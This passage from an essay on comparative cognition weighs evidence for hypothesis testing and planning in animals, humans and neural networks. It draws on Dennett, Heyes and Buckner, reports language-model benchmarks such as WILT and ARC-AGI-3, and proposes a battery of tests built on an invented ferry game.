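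Animals are harder to test in this way because researchers cannot tell them which features might matter. *1-Back reinforcement symbolic-matching by humans* (Zentall, Mueller and Peng, 2023) discusses a task that researchers have used instead. The task delays the feedback for each choice until the subject has completed the next trial, so a reward immediately follows a later choice rather than the one that earned it. This makes it harder for the reward to strengthen the response that earned it, though a memory trace of the earlier choice could bridge a short gap.

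### Dennett's argument that all learning is generate-and-test

Krechevsky and Spence treated hypotheses and reinforcement as rival explanations. Dennett (1981), in *Brainstorms*, argued that they are forms of the same process, which he called generate-and-test. One part of a system produces candidates, and another part keeps some and rejects the rest. Natural selection does this with organisms, and the law of effect does it with responses. Dennett thought any genuine learning must include this process.

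He started from the requirement that psychology must not explain intelligence by assuming something intelligent inside the head. He then treated learning as a system's redesign of itself, and asked where the information for the new design could come from:

1. If all of it comes from outside, as when a programmer rewrites a program, the system has not redesigned itself.
2. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the system is only unfolding and has not learned anything.
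3. In every other case, the old design leaves the new one open, and something arbitrary fills the gap.
4. Arbitrary changes will improve a system more often than chance only if the system can reject bad ones, using information it already has.

The last step is the test, so Dennett concluded that every process of genuine learning includes generate-and-test at one level at least.

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, gives Pavlovian conditioning as a counterexample. If a bell regularly comes before food, a simple change in the connections between neurons can link the two. The animal does not try out several links and keep the best. Pavlovian conditioning may also be older than learning from the consequences of actions. Researchers have found it in a worm with 302 neurons, but the surveys Godfrey-Smith used do not report the other kind of learning in that worm.

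Training a language model on text is also hard to fit to Dennett's formula, because the training program calculates from each error how to change the weights, rather than trying random changes and keeping the helpful ones. Training by reward fits much better because it starts from a randomly drawn action.

Dennett could reply that he allowed the arbitrary element to come from outside the system, as input that nobody designed. A system that responds selectively to such input would then count as testing it. But this makes "generating" mean little more than receiving, and his conclusion becomes too weak to be very informative about how a particular system learns.

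### Testing inside the head

In Dennett's account of evolution, Skinnerian creatures learn only by acting and getting results, so each mistake may injure them. Some of their descendants might develop what he called an inner environment, a part of the brain that gives feedback on possible actions before the animal carries them out. Natural selection would favour animals whose inner environment gave positive feedback mostly to useful actions. In the philosopher Karl Popper's phrase, this arrangement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".

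In the 1990s Dennett extended this to a ladder with four kinds of creature, which Godfrey-Smith summarises:

- Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection over generations.
- Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives.
- Popperian creatures test possible actions internally and carry out only the better ones.
- Gregorian creatures also use language and other social tools to draw on what others have discovered.

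Dennett sometimes counted any animal as Popperian if it used information about its surroundings to choose what to try first, a standard that would include fish. Godfrey-Smith objects that Pavlovian conditioning is enough for that. He thinks a Popperian creature needs an internal way of assessing the consequences of an action. In his view, only people clearly have one, though some mammals and birds may.

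This objection helps to answer whether inner selection is just stimulus-response learning carried out internally. The selection itself could be, since Dyna learns from simulated and real steps by the same rule. But the feedback has to come from a new source, and for an internal test, as for Epstein's covert responses, that source has to be a world model. Turchin's control of associating would supply candidates to test, but not the information needed to test them.

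Godfrey-Smith suggests that causal reasoning may be needed too. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. It could learn by association to expect fruit when the wind blows. But to get fruit by shaking the branch, when it has never done so by accident, it has to work out that its own action would have the same effect as the wind. Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a similar problem with a puzzle box in 2014. Two-year-old children solved it, but the crows only learned to repeat actions that brought food.

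Rejecting a bad action also differs from rejecting a false conjecture. An animal can learn that jumping a certain gap would be a mistake without forming a view about why. A conjecture such as "the black one is right" applies to many choices, including ones the learner has never faced. To test a conjecture, a learner may choose an action that brings no reward.

### A network that weighs rules

A network can learn to treat its input as evidence about a hidden rule. Suppose it is trained to predict the next number in many short lists of numbers between 1 and 100. For each list, a program picks a rule, which is "even numbers" 90% of the time and "powers of two from 2 to 64" the other 10%. It then draws numbers at random from the 50 that fit the first rule or the 6 that fit the second.

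The best possible prediction follows from Bayes's theorem, which multiplies each rule's initial probability by the probability that rule gives to the numbers seen so far. After the number 16, this gives 0.9 × 1/50 = 0.018 for even numbers and 0.1 × 1/6 = 0.0167 for powers of two. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 52% and 48%. The table shows what happens as the list goes on.

| Numbers so far | Even numbers | Powers of two | Chance that the next number is a power of two |
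|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 10% | 21% |
| 16 | 52% | 48% | 54% |
| 16, 8 | 11% | 89% | 90% |
| 16, 8, 32 | 2% | 98% | 99% |
| 16, 8, 32, 20 | 100% | 0% | 12% |

Training penalises any departure from the last column, so a network with enough capacity and data should come close to it. Its weights stay fixed while it reads a new list, so the changes from row to row must come from its response to the input. In 2020 Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks on prediction and choice tasks for which they could calculate the ideal Bayesian answer. The networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal learner, and their internal states also corresponded closely to its internal states.

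The last row looks very much like giving up a hypothesis. A single 20 reduces "powers of two" from 98% to nothing, whereas in Spence's model a strong tendency fades over several failures. But unlike Levine's students, the network does not commit to one rule after the number 16, and its prediction mixes both. Levine's method could distinguish the network from the students, because a mixture produces answers that often fit no single rule.

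Such a network also learns only from the lists people give it, which can cause an error when it has to act. If it continues a list by itself and happens to write 20, it may treat its own guess as evidence about the rule. Pedro Ortega and colleagues described this problem in 2021 and called it a self-delusion. A system that tests hypotheses has to distinguish its own actions from their results.

### Choosing the experiment

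The best-known test of how people choose their own experiments is the 2-4-6 task, which the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The experimenter has a rule for groups of three numbers and says that 2-4-6 fits it. The participant suggests other groups, hears whether each one fits, and announces the rule when confident. The rule is that the numbers increase. Only 6 of Wason's 29 students got it right the first time they announced a rule.

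Many people suspect that the numbers go up by two, and suggest more examples of that. The table shows why this does not help them:

| Suggested numbers | Even numbers rising by two | Any numbers rising by two | Any increasing numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | fits | fits | fits |
| 3-5-7 | does not fit | fits | fits |
| 1-2-9 | does not fit | does not fit | fits |

All three rules predict the same answer for 8-10-12, so the answer cannot eliminate any of them. Someone who believes the numbers rise by two needs to try something like 1-2-9, which should fail if the belief is right. Trying examples of one's own rule can sometimes refute it too, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. If the real rule were "even numbers rising by two", 3-5-7 would fail even though it fits the suspected rule.

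In 2024, Eryk Banatt and colleagues adapted the task into a test for language models called WILT. The rules vary, so a model cannot rely on having read about Wason's. It can try up to 30 groups of numbers before making one final guess at the rule. The best model at the time found only 28% of the rules. Some models were better at choosing informative groups, and others were better at inferring the rule from the answers. Those models are now several generations old, so this difference between the two skills is more interesting than the score.

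ARC-AGI-3 is a more recent test in which models must learn by experiment. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

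On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different set-up, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's input. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models from different companies. The gap suggests that much of the remaining difficulty on the standard set-up was in keeping track of earlier moves and results rather than in working out the rules. This would make sense, because a player that loses its record of failed hypotheses may test them again.

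These scores show that language models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by acting in it, but they are weaker evidence about how the models do so. A player can discover what a button does by pressing it at random, and can then repeat whatever worked. To show that a model tests hypotheses, researchers would need to find moves that make sense only as experiments, such as giving up points to distinguish two possible rules. They could also change the result of such a move and check whether the model drops the rule that the new result contradicts.

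### Who discovered the enzyme system?

It can be difficult to tell who first formed a scientific hypothesis. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that Anthropic was crediting its model with part of the discovery. A research group in Copenhagen disputes how much credit Claude deserves. The group says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times.

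Both accounts could be true, since "helped discover" covers a wide range of contributions. Claude may have elaborated or checked a hypothesis that people had already included in their findings, or it could have supplied the explanatory idea itself if the findings contained only puzzling data. A dated record of the exchanges would help settle this, because it could show who first stated the conjecture, what Claude had been given by then, and whether Claude proposed a test that the conjecture might have failed.

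## What would count as evidence

Two researchers can watch the same raven pick up a stone and disagree about whether it is planning, because they use different rules to infer mechanism from behaviour. The best-known rule, Morgan's canon, comes from the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, who wrote in 1894 that nobody should attribute an animal's action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. He ranked instinct lowest, intelligence guided by association above it, and reason highest. In practice, many psychologists treat associative learning as the default, so they count an experiment as evidence of reasoning or planning only if it rules out an associative explanation.

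### A candidate, but not the default

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2012), in *Simple minds*, defends associative explanations but rejects this use of them. Her main example is a study by Victoria Horner and colleagues, in which six female chimpanzees picked plastic tokens out of a bucket. Tokens of one colour brought banana to both the chooser and a neighbour, and tokens of the other colour only to the chooser. The chimpanzees chose the first colour more often when they had a neighbour, and chose at random when the next enclosure was empty. Horner and colleagues took this as evidence that chimpanzees are not indifferent to one another's welfare.

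But the banana came wrapped in noisy paper. Each chimpanzee heard rustling just before she ate, so the sound could have become rewarding in itself, like an animal trainer's click. The generous token led to rustling twice if there was a neighbour and only once if there was not. A chimpanzee with no interest in her neighbour could therefore have made the same choices.

Heyes argues that researchers should always consider associative learning, because it occurs in every major group of vertebrates and contributes to complex decisions in people, but she does not claim that this explanation is right. Lind similarly complains that people credit associative learning with the successes of game-playing programs but dismiss it as an explanation of what animals do. For Heyes, the next step is to find a case where the rival explanations predict different behaviour. Here, an experimenter could wrap the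 neighbour's banana in quiet cloth. The chooser's preference should then disappear if she likes the rustling, but remain if she likes her neighbour to eat, as long as she can see the neighbour eating.

Two arguments for preferring the associative explanation until someone does the experiment are open to objection. Morgan thought that a species could have a lower faculty without a higher one but not the reverse. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that Morgan's own account of how faculties evolve also allows the reverse. Others argue that reasoning should be rare because large brains use a lot of energy. But by the same logic, a species is more likely to reason if it has a large brain, a complicated social life or close relatives that reason.

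Delamater (2011), in *At the Interface of Learning and Cognition*, argues that parsimony favours an associative account wherever it is adequate. Heyes replies that there are many kinds of simplicity, and they often conflict. For example, a single habit is simpler than a map. But an animal relying on habits would need 90 separate routes to get from any of ten places to any other, whereas a map might need only a couple of dozen steps.

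Part of the canon survives these objections. Sober suggests calling one mechanism higher than another if it can produce everything the other can and more. A researcher can then put an animal in a situation where the extra abilities should appear. If they don't, this is evidence against the higher mechanism, and the researcher doesn't need a general preference for lower ones.

### When an associative model can fit any result

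Associative models have become much more powerful since Morgan's time. Enquist and colleagues' chaining model can learn the best possible behaviour in a wide range of natural situations. Researchers can also add parts to a model when it fails a test. In a standard test of reasoning about order, an animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The experimenter then offers B and D together for the first time. The animal has been rewarded on half of its encounters with each, so a preference for B looks like an inference from the order.

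In 1991 von Fersen and colleagues proposed another explanation, that a stimulus gains some value from the stimuli that appear beside it. If each stimulus gains a fifth of its better partner's reward rate, B has a value of 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7, because it has appeared with A, which always brought a reward. D's better partner is C, which brought a reward half the time, so D's value is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The animal then prefers B to D without any inference.

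The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2011), in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and ‘Mere Association’*, describes where this pattern seems to lead:

1. Cognitive and associative explanations of behaviour exclude each other.
2. Associative models will probably explain all behaviour eventually.
3. If cognition explains no behaviour, it does not exist.
4. Cognition therefore probably does not exist.

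Buckner replies that "associative" changes its meaning between the first two steps. In the first, it describes a simple kind of learning in an animal, different from reasoning. In the second, it describes a model that researchers have built from nodes and links. Such a model can represent a process that reasons, just as a black-and-white photograph can show a colourful scene. The Sokoban network, for example, consists of weighted links, yet it assembles routes and drops the blocked ones. Conversely, programmers have written a standard model of conditioning as a set of logical rules, but this does not turn conditioning into reasoning.

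If researchers want "associative" to exclude anything, they need a narrower definition. In a workshop abstract, Maguire proposes that a real associative link must form from regularities in the animal's experience and must have a direction, so that one thing can call up a second without the second calling up the first. Researchers have been slow to agree on any definition. Blaisdell and Weiss (2011), in *The Interface between Learning and Cognition*, thought the field was no closer to a consensus than when the debate began in earnest in the 1960s.

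In 2022 the philosopher Marta Halina argued that a powerful form of associative learning, which Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka call unlimited associative learning, can explain performance on the standard tests of causal reasoning. An animal that has it can attach value to new combinations of stimuli or actions and use those combinations as the basis for further learning. Halina wants researchers to work out a wider range of possible mechanisms and to study errors, biases and limits as well as successes, rather than design ever more elaborate tests to rule out this kind of learning.

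A simple calculation supports her advice. A result favours one explanation over another only if it was more probable under the first. Suppose that a planner would pass a certain test 90% of the time and a particular habit learner 10% of the time. A pass then favours planning by 9 to 1. But if a sceptic can respond by choosing another habit learner that also passes 90% of the time, the pass favours neither. Averaging over the habit learners proposed before the test is fairer. If half of them would pass 90% of the time and half 10%, their average pass rate is 50%, so a pass favours planning by 1.8 to 1 and a failure would favour habit by 5 to 1.

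If a default explanation can account for any result, no single result supports it. Its supporters need to propose a specific model and fix its settings in advance, so that it can be tested against rival models. Buckner suggests judging changes to a model by whether they also predict something new, such as how long an animal takes to respond or what it can no longer do after brain damage.

Even specific models may not be enough to tell two explanations apart. *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition* describes two models of food-storing birds that Johanni Brea and colleagues built in 2023. In one, the bird replays past experiences, and in the other, it links places and times to states such as hunger. Both models matched what real birds had done in the laboratory, so choosing between them requires an experiment for which they predict different results.

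### Beliefs, goals and words

Dennett proposed a more generous rule, which he called the intentional stance. To apply it, someone treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those goals. People who know nothing about a chess program's code often do this when they expect it to protect its queen. In Dennett's view, all a system needs in order to have beliefs and goals is for this method to reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour.

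Dennett was willing to take this stance even towards a thermostat, which "wants" the room to be at 65 degrees and "thinks" that closing a switch will warm it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett considers this too permissive in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993). He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. We could predict this behaviour by assuming that the creature wants food, but a single stimulus-response link predicts it equally well.

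Bennett would allow talk of beliefs and goals only where it unites behaviour that otherwise has nothing in common. An animal may chase, dig, climb or wait in response to different sights and smells. If the only thing these occasions share is that the animal could do something to get food, mentioning food in the explanation is justified. Tolman's rats probably meet this condition, but the simulated cat in its puzzle box does not.

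This is a good rule for talking about goals but not for identifying planners. Block's table machine works nothing out, yet it would meet Bennett's condition because its countless replies have little in common except that they make sense. Buckner argues that the inner process matters in practice because systems that pass the same test for different reasons may have little else in common, so passing does not show how they will behave elsewhere.

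The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested finding out which of these disagreements are only about words by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree.

| Question | What remains without the disputed word |
|---|---|
| Do ravens plan when they take the stone? | Whether they would leave it after coming to dislike the food, which is a question of fact |
| Does Lind's simulated raven plan? | Nothing, since everyone agrees that it stores values and never considers the future |
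| Does a thermostat want the room to be warm? | Nothing, since everyone agrees on how it works |
| Does a language model choose a rhyme in advance? | Whether changing an internal representation changes the earlier words, which is a question of fact |

Researchers identify "insight" differently in people and in animals. Shupe (2024), in *The irreconcilability of insight*, explains that psychologists who study people often identify it by the "aha" feeling their participants report. Animals cannot report feelings, so researchers look for sudden solutions that associative learning does not explain. A person might have the feeling after an associative process, and an animal might reason its way to an answer without the feeling. Finding "insight" in crows would therefore reveal little about insight in people.

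Disputes about words matter when the words affect what people expect. Someone who hears that an agent plans will expect it to cope when a familiar route closes, but that expectation may be wrong if "planning" means only that the agent prepares for the future.

### Four requirements

Evidence of planning is much stronger if it meets four requirements, each of which rules out a different alternative explanation. A system may still be able to plan even if the evidence fails to meet one of them.

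A test should use a situation that is new to the learner, because otherwise the learner may only be repeating a trained response. Researchers therefore have to know the training history, which is easier for a hand-raised bird than for a language model trained on much of the internet. Buckner notes that researchers often disagree about how new a task has to be. They can settle this for a given rival explanation by simulating it. If a simulated learner that reacts only to similarity also passes, the task is not new enough. Even in an entirely new situation, a learner may still succeed by using a general rule of thumb.

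If a learner changes its behaviour after a reward's value changes, without further practice, cached values for actions cannot explain the change unless the learner rehearses with a model. Associative learning could still explain it. Delamater describes experiments in which rats learned that a tone came before sugar water. Away from the tone, the researchers made the rats ill after they drank the sugar water. When the tone sounded again, the rats went less often to the place where the sugar water used to arrive. The tone must have reminded the rats of that particular reward, but a link between the two stimuli is enough for this. In one of the experiments, rats that heard the tone licked plain water as if it were sugar water, and showed signs of disgust if the sugar water had made them ill.

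Changing the path to an outcome is therefore a more demanding test than changing its worth, which is all that the two-step task does.

If a system does better with more time to compute and nothing new to look at, it was still working out its response after the stimulus arrived. This rules out a lookup table of responses and any rule that gives its answer at once. However, the system could also use the extra time to make out a blurred picture. To be evidence of planning, the benefit should therefore depend on how many steps the solution requires, not on how hard the scene is to see. If extra time does not help, that is only weak evidence against planning, since the system may already have had enough time.

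Finally, an intervention on the system's internal activity should change its behaviour in a way the researchers predicted. This excludes plans that a probe can read but the system does not use. The prediction has to specify the new behaviour, as it did in the Sokoban interventions, because almost any strong disturbance will change behaviour somehow. A successful intervention still does not prove that the altered representation is a plan, since the taxi network's compass also met this requirement and is not a plan.

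### A battery of tests for an invented game

Suppose engineers train a network by reward on an invented game called Harbour, then fix its weights. The screen shows twelve islands, the one-way ferries between them and two cargoes, tea and salt, with their prices. The player can take up to eight ferries and earns the price of the first cargo it reaches.

In some games, the tea is behind a gate that opens only for a player carrying the right lamp, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The player can take only one lamp from the starting island. A practice gate on that island leads nowhere, but the player can use it for 1 point to test whether a lamp works.

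The network might be any of these players, described here in their pure forms:

- A *memorised policy* repeats the moves that won on the most similar screen in training.
- A *learned heuristic* takes the ferry that ends nearest to the dearer cargo, and always carries the same lamp.
- A *planner* works out routes from the ferries on the screen, but treats the odds on the lamps as fixed.
- A *hypothesis-tester* conjectures which lamp works and tests the conjecture, but chooses its ferries by the heuristic.

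Tea is worth 10 points and salt 5. A guess at the lamp earns about 3.3 points on average (10/3), so the planner chooses the salt. The hypothesis-tester tries red and, if that fails, green. If both fail, the answer must be blue. It loses one point per test and needs one test a third of the time and two otherwise, so it loses 1.7 points on average and keeps about 8.3.

| Test | Memorised policy | Learned heuristic | Planner | Hypothesis-tester |
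|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training map with a direct route | wins | wins | wins | wins |
| New map with a direct route | near chance | wins | wins | wins |
| Training map with the prices swapped | goes for the tea as before | goes for the salt | goes for the salt | goes for the salt |
| Training map with a ferry removed, leaving only a detour | gets stuck | gets stuck | takes the detour | gets stuck |
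| New maps with long detours and extra time before the first move | no benefit | no benefit | solves more maps | no benefit |
| Gate with an unknown lamp | carries the lamp from a similar game | carries its usual lamp | goes for the salt | tests, and carries blue untested if red and green fail |
| Change to the activity that encodes a later ferry | no predicted effect | no predicted effect | earlier ferries change to fit | no predicted effect |
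| Change from "red failed" to "red worked" in the network's activity | no predicted effect | no predicted effect | no predicted effect | carries red |

A real network could both plan and test hypotheses. Lowering the value of tea to 6 points would help to show whether it does. Testing would then leave about 4.3 points, less than the salt is worth. An agent that could only test hypotheses would still test the lamps, because tea is worth more than salt, but one that could also plan would go straight for the salt.

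Winning on training maps doesn't show whether a network plans. A result that is harder to interpret would be a network that takes short detours on new maps but does no better with extra time, and in which researchers can find no plan to change. It might plan quickly, in a form that nobody can read yet, or it might have learned a better heuristic, such as avoiding islands with few ferries out. Its errors could help distinguish these explanations. A planner with limited time should fail more often as detours get longer, whereas a network using a heuristic should fail on maps that break its rule, even when the detour is short. An example is a map where the only route runs through an island with a single ferry out.

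The lamp test has a similar weakness. Training by reward could produce a fixed routine of trying red, then green, and then carrying blue. To check, the researchers could show the network something that never happened in training, such as another boat failing to get through the gate with a green lamp. A hypothesis-tester should rule out green and need only one test, of red or of blue. The routine would still try green whenever red failed. If the network skipped green, that would be good evidence that it uses results to eliminate possibilities. If it tried green anyway, the result would be inconclusive, because the network might test hypotheses but never have learned that another boat's failure is evidence about its own lamp.
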